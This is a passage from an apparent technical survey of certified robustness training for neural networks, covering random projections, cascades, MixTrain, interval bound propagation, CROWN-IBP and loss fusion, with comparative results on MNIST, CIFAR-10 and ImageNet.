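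In a like-for-like comparison, random projections raised the error by half a percentage point, or 51 of the 10,000 test images. Some of that difference may be chance, because only one result was reported for each method. For perturbations bounded in ℓ2 norm, where the projections use normal instead of Cauchy noise, they did slightly better, with an error of 56.32% compared with 56.48% for the exact bound. Any loss on MNIST is therefore small. The same comparison wasn't possible on CIFAR-10, because exact training was easy to run only on MNIST, so it is untested whether the loss stays small on the networks that needed projections.

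The number of projections seems to matter little. On MNIST, training with ten gave a test error comparable to exact training, even though the median of ten draws is a rough estimate. Each epoch took less than a minute on one GPU and used less than 700 MB. The noise in the estimate also narrowed the gap between training and test error, which suggests that it acts as a regularizer.

### Cascades and their faulty certificate

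The bound on the loss penalises large coefficients and therefore large weights. Wong and colleagues found that many filters in their trained networks had shrunk to exactly zero, leaving much of each network unused. They tried to compensate by training a sequence of networks, called a cascade. The first network trains on all the images, and each later one trains only on the images that the earlier networks could not certify. To classify a new image, the cascade runs the networks in order and returns the first certified prediction.

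On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a cascade of residual networks lowered the reported certified error from 46.11% to 36.41% but raised standard error from 31.72% to 35.93%. Standard error rose much more on MNIST at ε = 0.3, from 14.87% to 33.64% for the small network. Later networks in a cascade are trained only on difficult images, and their mistakes count towards the total.

The lower certified error is not valid, however. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade can certify an image and still change its answer within the perturbation region, even if every network's own certificate is correct. Suppose the first network cannot certify an image and the second certifies it as "cat". The first network may certify another image in the same region as "dog", and the cascade then returns "dog" without consulting the second network. The second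 network would still answer "cat" there, but its certificate does not cover which network the cascade uses.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this weakness and ran it on cascades that Wong and colleagues had released:

| Cascade | Claimed certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy of best single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network trained with the exact bound, ε = 0.1 | 96.33% | 11.17% | 95.54% |
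| MNIST, large network, ε = 0.3 | 65.50% | 9.65% | 58.02% |
| CIFAR-10, large network, ε = 2/255 | 64.87% | 58.15% | 52.65% |
| CIFAR-10, large network, ε = 8/255 | 20.83% | 17.15% | 16.04% |

On MNIST the cascades were far less robust than a single network. They did better on CIFAR-10, where their accuracy under attack stayed above the best single network's certified accuracy. But an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it remains unclear whether the CIFAR-10 cascades were an improvement. Mangal and colleagues could not test the cascade behind the 36.41% result because the released version contained only one network. The proof still applies to that cascade, so the best valid certified error from this work at ε = 2/255 is the single network's 46.11%.

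### MixTrain: bounding only a sample of the images

Projections reduce the number of vectors for each bound. MixTrain reduces the number of images that need a bound at all. In each batch of 50, it computes the ordinary loss for every image but the bound on the loss for only k of them, chosen at random, and minimises

(1 − α) · (average ordinary loss) + α · (average bound on the loss over the k images)

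This sampling resembles ordinary training, where each batch is already a sample of the training set. Wang and colleagues compared the bounds for 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images with those for all 50,000 and found very similar distributions. A small k makes each step noisier, but training still minimises the same objective on average. The sampling does not affect the certificate, because verification after training covers every test image.

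After each epoch, the weight α goes up by 0.05 if accuracy on a sample of the training images is above a chosen target, and down by 0.05 otherwise. On the small CIFAR-10 network, this rule gave a certified accuracy of 37.6%, compared with 30.9% for a constant α of 0.5, with almost the same standard accuracy.

The choice of k has a clear price. These are the results for the small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255:

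| Images bounded per batch | Training time | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 71.1% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 45 minutes | 70.7% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 1 hour 18 minutes | 69.7% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 2 hours 42 minutes | 70.7% | 45.4% |

At k = 1, the run takes only a third longer than the 11 minutes of ordinary training, but certified accuracy is almost eight points lower than at k = 20.

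Wang and colleagues also gave MixTrain and the projection method 12 hours each on the large CIFAR-10 network. MixTrain reached 74.1% standard and 50.2% certified accuracy, while the projection method reached 61.9% and 49.4%. This comparison favours MixTrain, because the projection method completes only about 20 of its usual 60 epochs in that time, at 2.157 seconds per batch. In Wong and colleagues' full run, the same design reached 68.7% standard and 53.4% certified accuracy. MixTrain's standard accuracy was about five points higher than in that run, and its certified accuracy was about three points lower. MixTrain also used a different linear relaxation, so sampling may not account for the whole difference.

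### Why the experiments stopped at CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote the irony that the largest dataset in their paper about scaling is CIFAR-10, but they argue that they scaled the size of the network. Training on a much larger dataset would have taken too long. At the residual network's speed, one epoch on the 1.28 million images of downscaled ImageNet would take about 12 hours if the images were as small as CIFAR-10's. They have four times as many pixels, so an epoch would take about two days and 60 epochs about four months, not counting the extra time needed for 1,000 classes.

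MixTrain went further and used Tiny ImageNet, but with images cropped to 32×32 pixels. With an ε of 0.007, less than two steps on the brightness scale, it reached 26.2% standard and 19.4% certified accuracy after 12 hours. Ordinary training reached 36.2% standard accuracy. The projection method reached 14.4% standard and 5.1% certified accuracy, but its measured speed implies only about six passes through the training set.

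Longer runs would not have solved the accuracy problem at larger ε. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small digit network with Wong and colleagues' method while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. The weights in the layer they tracked did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank while certified error rose. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on linear relaxations restricts the network too much when ε is large, which is consistent with the unused filters that Wong and colleagues had found. They also considered the method too slow, even with projections and MixTrain. On that network, training with it took eight times as long as training with their own hybrid method, CROWN-IBP.

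By then, interval bound propagation, which takes much less computation, was also achieving lower certified error at large ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best single network trained with projections had a certified error of 43.10%, while Zhang and colleagues reported a best result of 8.55% for interval bound propagation.

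## Interval bounds: a certificate for about two forward passes

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer, without linear relaxation. It then uses the last layer's bounds to bound the margins. On the digit network, this takes two vectors per image, compared with 200 for random projections and 784 or more for the exact computation. The bounds are far looser than those from linear relaxation, but in 2018 networks trained with them reached lower certified error than earlier methods in most settings, and one was the first to get a meaningful certificate on a version of ImageNet.

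### The two rules

IBP describes the range of each value by its midpoint μ and its radius r, which is half the width of the range. At the input, μ is the unmodified image and every radius is ε. A layer of weights that computes Wx + b changes them as follows:

new midpoint = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The midpoint passes through the layer as an ordinary image would. The radius calculation uses absolute values because each input can move either way, and an output is highest when every input moves in whichever direction raises it.

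A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so input limits l = μ − r and u = μ + r give output limits max(0, l) and max(0, u). Applying the activation function to both limits works for any function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid. An unstable ReLU needs no special treatment and adds no vectors.

Each layer of weights therefore takes two matrix multiplications, compared with one in an ordinary forward pass. Gowal and colleagues point out that working with lower and upper limits throughout would take four, because positive and negative weights must be handled separately. Switching between the two descriptions at each ReLU adds little arithmetic.

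A single forward sweep of the midpoints and radii gives the limits for every hidden unit. On the small digit network, Gowal and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds per epoch for IBP, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for PGD training, which gives no certificate. The projection method of Wong and colleagues, with 50 projections, took two minutes per epoch, about 34 times as long as IBP. The overhead of IBP should stay similar on larger networks, because the extra work in each layer is proportional to the layer's ordinary work.

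### What the intervals leave out

In the linear-relaxation example above, x₁ and x₂ have midpoint 0 and radius 1. The hidden units z₁ and z₂ then have midpoint 0 and radius 2, and the resulting range of −2 to 2 is exact. After the ReLUs, both outputs range from 0 to 2, with midpoint 1 and radius 1. The margin, 3.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), therefore has midpoint 1.5 and radius 2, which gives a lower bound of −0.5.

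The input is safe, since the true minimum is 1.5, and the linear relaxation proved a margin of at least 0.5. Intervals cannot certify it because their bound of −0.5 assumes that both ReLUs output 2 at the same time. ReLU(z₁) reaches 2 only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, and ReLU(z₂) only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. Interval bounds are computed for each unit separately, so they lose the units' shared dependence on the inputs. The linear relaxation keeps this dependence because its coefficients are propagated back to the input, where the two contributions of x₂ cancel.

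The error builds up from layer to layer. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse it for networks without ReLUs, where both the true range and the interval can be computed exactly. For layers W₁ to W_L, and with every input radius equal to ε, the radii of the outputs are

true radius: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

interval radius: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

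The interval radius takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel as they can in the true radius, which takes absolute values after multiplying.

Suppose a network applies the layer z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ repeatedly, with no ReLUs in between. Two such layers produce 2x₁ and 2x₂, whose true radius is 2ε, but interval bounds give 4ε. After four layers the true radius is 4ε and the interval radius is 16ε, and every further pair of layers doubles the ratio. After 20 layers the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

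Mao and colleagues prove that the same thing happens on average in networks with random initial weights. The ratio of the true radius to the interval radius, which they call tightness, falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with width. In their experiments, the results largely carry over to ReLU networks. This agrees with Wong and Kolter's result for a random network with four hidden layers, where the layer-by-layer range of one output was about 600 times as wide as the true range.

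However, the looseness depends on the weights, which training can change. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks (2020)* has a theorem implying that intervals can be enough to verify certain ℓ∞ robustness properties, and Mao and colleagues show that training on interval bounds makes them tighter. Whether interval training could work therefore depended on which networks it would find, so it could not be judged from the looseness measured on random weights.

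### DiffAI

Interval training grew out of abstract interpretation, a theory from program analysis for describing infinitely many possible behaviours in a finite way. *PaRoT* (2020), a later framework for robust training, explains the theory's two components. An abstract domain is a type of simple shape that stands in for the true set of values. An abstract transformer is a rule for one operation that takes a shape containing every possible input and returns one containing every possible output. If the shapes are boxes, with one interval per unit, the transformers are the two IBP rules.

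*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) used abstract interpretation to certify the robustness of networks that had already been trained. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) applied it during training. Its system, DiffAI, computes the shapes with differentiable operations, so ordinary training software can adjust the weights to lower the resulting bound on the loss. DiffAI offers several domains that balance speed against precision. Besides boxes, it supports zonotopes, which are slanted shapes that retain some of the links between units.

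According to Zhang and colleagues, the box domain let DiffAI train much larger networks than Raghunathan and colleagues' semidefinite method could handle at the time. They list a certified error of 3.4% for DiffAI on MNIST at ε = 0.1, compared with 3.67% for the projection method. That comparison is uncertain because, according to Gowal and colleagues, DiffAI normalised images differently and so used different values of ε. They left it out of their main results for that reason. A follow-up, *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), extended DiffAI to the deep architectures ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100. According to that paper, the first attempts at provable training were limited to networks with at most two convolutional layers.

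DiffAI had shown that training with boxes was feasible, but it was unclear whether boxes could compete on accuracy. Gowal and colleagues read the earlier work as concluding that good certificates needed tighter relaxations, and they set out to show that boxes were enough with the right training procedure.

### Making interval training competitive

One of their changes tightens the bound at the last layer. The simplest way to bound a margin is to compute an interval for each logit, then subtract the wrong class's upper bound from the true class's lower bound. This ignores that both logits depend on the same hidden units. Suppose a hidden unit a lies between 0 and 2, the true logit is 3a + 1 and the wrong one is 2a. The true logit is at least 1 and the wrong one at most 4, which gives a margin of at least −3. But the margin is a + 1, which is at least 1.

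Since no ReLU follows the last layer, the margin is itself a linear function of the last hidden layer. Gowal and colleagues compute its weights first, by subtracting the weights of the two logits, and only then apply the interval rule. (The example network above is already in this form, so merging would not improve its bound of −0.5.)

They also changed the loss. DiffAI used a softplus loss, which penalises each margin separately. Gowal and colleagues put the bounds on all the margins into one cross-entropy, and mixed it with the ordinary loss:

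loss = κ · (ordinary cross-entropy) + (1 − κ) · (cross-entropy computed from the margin bounds)

Training starts with κ = 1, so that the network first learns to classify unmodified images. The weight κ then falls linearly to 0.5 or 0, whichever gave the better result. A higher final value favours standard accuracy. Zhang and colleagues later measured this trade-off for IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Lowering the final κ from 0.5 to 0 raised standard error from 49.01% to 58.43% and reduced certified error from 72.68% to 70.81%.

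The most important change was raising ε gradually. At the start of training the weights are random, and the intervals can grow enormously from layer to layer, especially in large networks. With ε = 0 the intervals have no width, and the two parts of the loss are equal. Gowal and colleagues therefore started ε at zero and increased it linearly to its target, a phase known as the warm-up. On MNIST, ε stayed at zero for the first 2,000 of 60,000 training steps and rose over the next 10,000. When they left out the warm-up at ε = 0.4, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the same as predicting "one" for every digit.

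The target ε could also be higher than the ε they wanted to certify. They trained their best MNIST network for both ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3 at ε = 0.4, and on CIFAR-10 they trained with an ε 10% above the test value.

To separate the effects of the merged last layer and the new loss, they trained three networks on MNIST at ε = 0.4, ten times per setting. All runs included the warm-up. The table gives the median certified error, measured with interval bounds.

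| Training method | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus loss | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
| Softplus loss, merged last layer | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| Cross-entropy | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| Cross-entropy, merged last layer | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

Cross-entropy improved the result at every network size. Merging the last layer helped the small network considerably under the softplus loss, but with cross-entropy it gained less than a percentage point there and almost nothing on the larger networks. Network size mattered more than either change. With the full recipe, the large network's error was more than eight points below the small one's. IBP needs little compute, so it could train the large network, which has 230,000 hidden units on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues could not get the projection method to scale beyond the medium network,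 which has 47,000.

### Results on small images

Gowal and colleagues trained networks with IBP and with the projection method, and verified both with an exact solver. If the solver failed to verify an image within ten minutes, they tried a linear program, and if that also failed, they counted the image as an error. For the IBP networks, they also reported what the interval bounds could certify on their own.

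| Dataset | ε | Standard error, IBP | Certified error, IBP, intervals only | Certified error, IBP, exact solver | Certified error, projection method, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.92% | 2.23% | 3.01% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.66% | 4.53% | 4.48% | 7.27% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 8.21% | 8.05% | 26.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 29.84% | 55.88% | 49.98% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.51% | 68.44% | 67.96% | 79.21% |
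| SVHN | 0.01 | 14.82% | 39.35% | 37.60% | 37.96% |

The advantage of IBP grows with ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, its certified error was less than a third of the projection method's, and its standard error was 1.66% instead of 13.52%. Part of this gap comes from IBP's larger network, but Gowal and colleagues report that IBP also outperformed the projection method by a wide margin at equal network sizes, except on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. In that case, IBP needed the large network to match Gowal and colleagues' own run of the projection method, and its certified error was still above the 46.11% that Wong and colleagues had reported for their residual network.

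For most of these networks, the interval bounds certify almost as many images as the exact solver. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the difference is 16 images out of 10,000. The small gap shows how much training tightened the bounds. It also makes verification fast, since an interval certificate for a test image takes about as long as two ordinary predictions. CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 is again the exception, with almost 6% of the test images certified only by the slower exact solver.

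Longer training used up some of the time saved per epoch. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 3,200 epochs on 32 TPU cores (Google's processors for machine learning), whereas Wong and colleagues had trained for 60.

### The added attack behind the CIFAR-10 figure

Reaching 67.96% certified error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 required adding a loss term from PGD training to the published recipe, as Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote. Without this term, certified error was 72.91% with the slower solvers and 73.52% with interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues got this information directly from Gowal and colleagues, and Gowal also co-wrote the later paper, so there is little reason to doubt it.

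The correction reduces IBP's lead over the projection method from about 11 percentage points to 6. It also means that training this network takes more than two extra forward passes per image, because PGD needs several passes of its own.

Interval training alone has since done better. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists a certified accuracy of 35.28%, or an error of 64.72%, for a retuned version of IBP. That figure comes from the CTBENCH comparison, which used a different network and a newer verifier. The original recipe therefore fell short of the published number for some reason other than the interval bound.

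### Downscaled ImageNet

Gowal and colleagues also trained, to their knowledge, the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet images. They used downscaled ImageNet, cropping its 64×64 images to 56×56. The network was a WideResNet-10-10, a residual network with few layers but many channels in each. It had 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units, about 17 times as many units as the largest network Wong and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10.

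Training ran for 160 epochs on 32 TPU cores. With 1,024 images per batch, that comes to 200,000 steps. The first 10,000 used ordinary training, and the next 100,000 raised ε to its target. An exact solver was too slow for a network of this size, so the certified error comes from interval bounds alone. The results are for ε = 1/255.

| Training method | Standard error | Error under PGD attack | Certified error |
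|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100.00% | none obtained |
| PGD | 51.52% | 70.03% | none obtained |
| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

A network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but has a certified error of 99.9%, or about 10 certified images out of the 10,000 used for testing. The IBP network had 613, so its certificates reflect something it had learned about the images.

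The IBP network, though, classifies only 16% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 51% for ordinary training. PGD training lowers standard accuracy by less than three points, and its network withstands the attack on 30% of the images, more than three times as many as the IBP network. Nobody can prove that those images are safe from other attacks, but choosing the IBP network for its proofs means giving up a great deal of accuracy. Gowal and colleagues say their results pale next to those of larger networks without certificates, and cite one with an error of 16.1% on ImageNet.

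A tighter verifier could have certified at most another three percentage points of the images on this network, because the network misclassifies 90.88% of them either unmodified or under a PGD attack. Most of these errors occur on the unmodified images. IBP had made the computation for a 1,000-class dataset feasible, at least on 32 TPU cores, but the trained network had lost more than two thirds of its standard accuracy.

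## One linear-relaxation pass, and a cost that no longer grows with the number of classes

Linear relaxation bounds the margins tightly, but most of its computation goes into bounding the hidden units. IBP can bound the hidden units with about as much computation as two forward passes, but its bounds on the margins are loose. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden units and linear relaxation only for the margins. Training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with IBP and gave lower certified error at every ε they tried. The computation still grew with the number of classes, which ruled out ImageNet. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed that dependence by bounding the training loss directly, and trained on 1,000 classes with four GPUs.

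### Forward with intervals, backward with lines

CROWN-IBP first runs an ordinary IBP pass, which gives the limits l and u for every hidden unit and an interval bound on each margin.

The second pass carries the margins' coefficients back to the input, as Wong and Kolter's dual network does, but it bounds unstable ReLUs differently. Wong and Kolter use the slope u/(u − l) whatever the sign of the coefficient. CROWN-IBP uses the rule from CROWN, a 2018 bound for verifying trained networks, which keeps that slope for negative coefficients but sets the slope of the lower line αz separately for positive ones. CROWN sets α to 1 when u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU.

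In the two-ReLU example from the earlier sections, the backward pass gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin, compared with −0.5 from IBP, so CROWN-IBP certifies this input but IBP does not. CROWN-IBP matches the full linear relaxation here because interval limits are exact in the first hidden layer. In deeper layers the intervals are too wide, which enlarges the triangles and makes the final bound looser than CROWN's.

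### Moving from the tight bound to the interval bound

CROWN-IBP has two lower bounds for each margin, and the training loss uses a weighted average of them:

bⱼ = β · (bound from the backward pass) + (1 − β) · (bound from IBP)

The average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss computed from bⱼ is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the perturbation region. As in IBP training, Zhang and colleagues can add the ordinary loss, weighted by κ.

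In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, β starts at 1 and falls linearly to 0 while ε rises to its target. The tight bound matters most early in training, when the weights have not yet adapted to interval bounds and the IBP loss provides little useful signal. Training on linear relaxations alone restricts the weights too much at large ε, so the method shifts to IBP later. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average difference between the two bounds on a large MNIST network and a large CIFAR-10 network. The backward pass gave much tighter bounds when ε began to rise, but the difference had shrunk almost to zero by the end of the warm-up. Once β reaches 0, the backward pass is unnecessary, so each remaining epoch is as fast as in IBP training.

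Once a network has been trained this way, linear relaxation can be a worse verifier than interval bounds. On a small MNIST network trained with IBP for ε = 0.3, the certified error was 10.68% with interval bounds, 65.26% with CROWN, and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's bound.

A small network that Xu and colleagues use as a worked example shows how a relaxation with lines can lose to intervals. Let x₁ range from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3, and let the network compute

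a₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)

output = −2 · ReLU(4a₁ − 2a₂) + ReLU(2a₁ + a₂)

The output's true minimum is −33, and intervals give a lower bound of −56. A backward pass with α = 0 improves this to −42. But the input of a₂ ranges from −10 to 18, so CROWN's rule sets α = 1. The lower line then falls to −10, although a ReLU never outputs less than 0, and the bound loosens to −66. Setting α = 0 never gives a looser bound than intervals, because the lower line matches the interval's lower bound and the upper line never exceeds its upper bound. CROWN's choice often gives a tighter bound than α = 0, but it can also be looser than intervals, as it is here.

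### What the hybrid costs

Full CROWN runs a backward computation for every hidden unit to find the limits, then another for every margin. Zhang and colleagues compare running times for a network with L layers of n units each and K classes. An ordinary forward pass takes time proportional to Ln². Full CROWN takes about Ln times as long as a forward pass, where Ln is roughly the number of hidden units. CROWN-IBP takes about K times as long as a forward pass, because only the margins need the backward computation. On Wong and Kolter's digit network, that reduces the factor from several thousand to about nine.

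Starting from the margins is also efficient on graphics cards. To bound units inside a convolutional network, CROWN has to multiply convolutional layers together. No efficient operation exists for this, so existing software either unfolds the small filters into huge matrices or uses sparse matrices, and both are slow. CROWN-IBP starts from the last layer, which is a small ordinary matrix, and can carry its rows back through each convolution with the transposed convolution used to compute gradients.

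On a small MNIST network, CROWN-IBP was eight times as fast as the projection method and used a quarter of the memory. The advantage was larger on bigger networks. The table gives total training times on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

| Dataset and network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Projection method (50 projections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two convolutional layers with 4 and 8 filters | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 28 minutes |
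| MNIST, three convolutional layers with 64 to 128 filters | 17 minutes | 61 minutes | 45 hours |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers with 8 and 16 filters | 12 minutes | 19 minutes | 40 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers with 32 to 64 filters | 23 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 hours |

The projection method took between 2 and 44 times as long as CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP's overhead over IBP was well below the factor of nine expected from the number of margins. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the backward pass runs only during the warm-up and uses the graphics card more fully than IBP does.

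### Certified error on small images

Zhang and colleagues ran both methods themselves on Gowal and colleagues' large network, with three settings for κ, the weight of the ordinary loss. These are the results with the lowest certified error for each method.

| Dataset | ε | Standard error, IBP | Certified error, IBP | Standard error, CROWN-IBP | Certified error, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
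| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% | 2.75% | 1.17% | 2.24% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.12% | 8.47% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 2.74% | 14.80% | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 39.22% | 55.19% | 28.48% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 68.97% | 78.12% | 66.06% | 76.80% |

(For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the text of the paper gives 8.55% instead of the 8.47% in its results table.)

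The largest gain is on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where IBP had done worse than the projection method. Gowal and colleagues had published a certified error of 55.88% with interval bounds, and CROWN-IBP lowered it to 46.03%. This run kept β at 1 throughout, so it never switched to intervals, and the certificates come from the backward pass. Its certified error is only 0.08 points, or eight test images, below Wong and colleagues' 46.11%, but its error on clean images is also about three points lower.

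At ε = 8/255, the method improved on IBP by about four points. It also gave a better trade-off between standard and certified error. By varying κ, Zhang and colleagues could reach a certified error of 70% with a standard error of roughly 45%, compared with about 55% for IBP.

Better bounds early in training account for most of CROWN-IBP's improvement over IBP on MNIST at the larger ε values. CROWN-IBP also used a longer schedule there, but it still reached 7.01% at ε = 0.3 and 12.84% at ε = 0.4 on the IBP schedule, and IBP did one to two points worse on the longer schedule than on its own.

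CROWN-IBP was also more reliable than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized networks with each method, keeping half the weight on the ordinary loss at the end of training. The worst IBP network had a certified error of 97.93%, compared with 76.66% for the worst CROWN-IBP network, even though the IBP network's standard error was 54.12%.

The main CIFAR-10 runs used 32 TPU cores to match Gowal and colleagues' hardware. Training on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs gave nearly the same errors, 45.50% at ε = 2/255 and 67.11% at ε = 8/255. On these GPUs, the large network took about 25 hours to train with CROWN-IBP and 11 hours with IBP.

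### One row of coefficients for every class

The backward pass carries a separate row of coefficients for each margin. Each margin weights the last hidden layer differently, so it has its own worst case and its own choice of linear bounds at the ReLUs. A batch of 110 ImageNet images, with 999 margins each, would send 109,890 rows through the network, and training would have to store the coefficients at every layer to compute gradients.

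The backward pass takes O(Kr) time, where K is the number of classes and r is the time for one ordinary pass. IBP takes O(r) time regardless of the number of classes. This difference is why IBP could train on downscaled ImageNet in 2018 but CROWN-IBP later could not.

### Loss fusion

Training needs only an upper bound on the loss for each image. Xu and colleagues treat the loss as the last layer of the network, which lets them skip the intermediate step of bounding individual margins. They call this technique loss fusion.

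In terms of the margins, the cross-entropy loss is L = log S, where S = 1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ). An upper bound on S therefore gives an upper bound on L. S is a single output, but it depends on the margins through the exponential, which is not linear. The method therefore relaxes the exponential much as it relaxes a ReLU. The forward IBP pass has already supplied limits lⱼ and uⱼ for each margin. The graph of exp(−m) is convex, so between these limits it lies below the straight line that joins its two end points:

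exp(−mⱼ) ≤ exp(−lⱼ) − sⱼ(mⱼ − lⱼ), where sⱼ = (exp(−lⱼ) − exp(−uⱼ))/(uⱼ − lⱼ)

Adding these inequalities for all wrong classes gives

S ≤ 1 + Σ (exp(−lⱼ) + sⱼlⱼ) − Σ sⱼmⱼ

Only the last sum depends on the picture. It is a weighted sum of the margins, so it is a single linear function of the last hidden layer. The method merges the 999 rows into one before the backward pass, then propagates that row back to the input to find the lowest value of Σ sⱼmⱼ. Substituting this value into the inequality bounds S, and taking the logarithm bounds the loss.

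The time falls from O(Kr) to O(r), the same order as IBP and ordinary training. The last layer still computes K logits, as in any classifier, but the rest of the network no longer repeats its computation for each class.

### What the bound on the exponential gives away

The drawback is that the straight line may lie far above the exponential. In the two-ReLU example, suppose the margin belongs to the only wrong class. The margin's true minimum is 1.5, so the loss is at most log(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.20. The interval bound of −0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.97 on the loss, and the CROWN-IBP bound of 0.5 gives 0.47.

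For loss fusion, the interval limits of the margin are −0.5 and 3.5, and the line between them has s = 0.405. The backward pass gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin, where the line's height is 1.244, so the loss is at most log(1 + 1.244), or about 0.81. Fusion achieves only about a third of CROWN-IBP's improvement over IBP here, even though both methods get the same lower bound on the margin.

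The loss of precision grows with the width of the interval. Suppose IBP bounds a margin between −20 and 20, while the backward pass gives a lower bound of 0. The CROWN-IBP loss is then log 2, or 0.69. The straight line is half as high at 0 as at −20, so the fused bound is about 19.3, compared with 20 for IBP. Raising ε slowly from zero helps limit this loss of precision, since the line stays close to the curve when intervals are narrow.

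With several wrong classes, fusion can also give a tighter bound, because it uses the single image that is worst for all of them together. Take two margins, 1 + x and 1 − x, where x ranges from −1 to 1. Each can fall to 0, but not at the same x. Bounding them separately gives a loss bound of log 3, or 1.10. In the fused sum, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.76, exactly the largest possible loss.

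Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is at least as tight as the one obtained by putting the margin bounds into the loss, provided both use the same margin limits. They add that this condition generally doesn't hold when fusion is compared with CROWN-IBP, because fusion takes its margin limits from IBP, while CROWN-IBP computes better ones in its backward pass. Either method can therefore have the tighter bound.

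The fused loss is, however, guaranteed never to exceed the IBP loss if the ReLUs use the zero line as their lower bound. The backward pass then never gives a lower value than the intervals do, and the straight line meets the exponential exactly at the interval's lower limit. With CROWN's adaptive line, the backward pass can fall below the interval bound, as it did in the example with two hidden layers, so the guarantee no longer applies.

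### Bounds for any computation graph

Treating the loss as a layer requires software that can bound exponentials and sums as well as ReLUs. Earlier programs supported only particular architectures. According to Xu and colleagues, Wong and colleagues' code handled sequential and residual networks with ReLUs, and anyone using a different architecture had to derive and program the bounds by hand. Xu and colleagues compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers derived each network's gradients themselves.

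Their library, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds from an existing PyTorch model. (LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", their name for the family of methods that includes CROWN.) The library represents the model as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries one operation's result to another. Automatic differentiation has a gradient rule for each type of operation and applies these rules from the output back to the inputs. auto_LiRPA does the same with bounding rules. Each rule takes the coefficients on an operation's output and returns coefficients on its inputs and a constant, such that the new expression still bounds the old one.

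The procedure starts with a coefficient of 1 on the final output and 0 on everything else. It then processes one node at a time, applying the node's rule, adding the resulting coefficients to those of the node's inputs, and setting the node's own coefficient to zero. A node may feed several others, as in a skip connection, so the program counts how many of those are left and processes the node only when the count reaches zero. By then, all contributions to the node's coefficient have been added and have cancelled where they can. At the end, only the inputs have coefficients, and the program finds the worst case over the perturbation region. Each step replaces an expression with a valid bound on it, so the final result is valid for any graph without loops.

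Unlike a gradient, a bound also depends on the range of values that each nonlinear operation can receive. Full CROWN finds these ranges by running the whole procedure once for every intermediate node, which would be far too slow for training. The program can instead get them from an IBP pass, an approach that generalises CROWN-IBP to any architecture. A third option is to carry linear bounds forward from the inputs. The computation this takes grows with the number of perturbed input values, so it suits networks with few inputs and many outputs.

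Most rules cover one of three kinds of operation. Linear operations such as convolutions need no relaxation. Functions of one value, such as ReLU and the exponential, lie between two lines. Products of two varying values, which occur in the attention layers of language models, lie between two linear functions of both values.

Xu and colleagues tested the last group on a small Transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. An adversary could replace up to six words with synonyms, and the program used dynamic programming to find the worst such combination. Training with the hybrid bound gave an average certified accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 76.6% for IBP. The library can also treat the weights as the perturbed inputs, and they used this to train small networks whose loss provably changes little when the weights are perturbed.

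### Time per epoch on Tiny ImageNet

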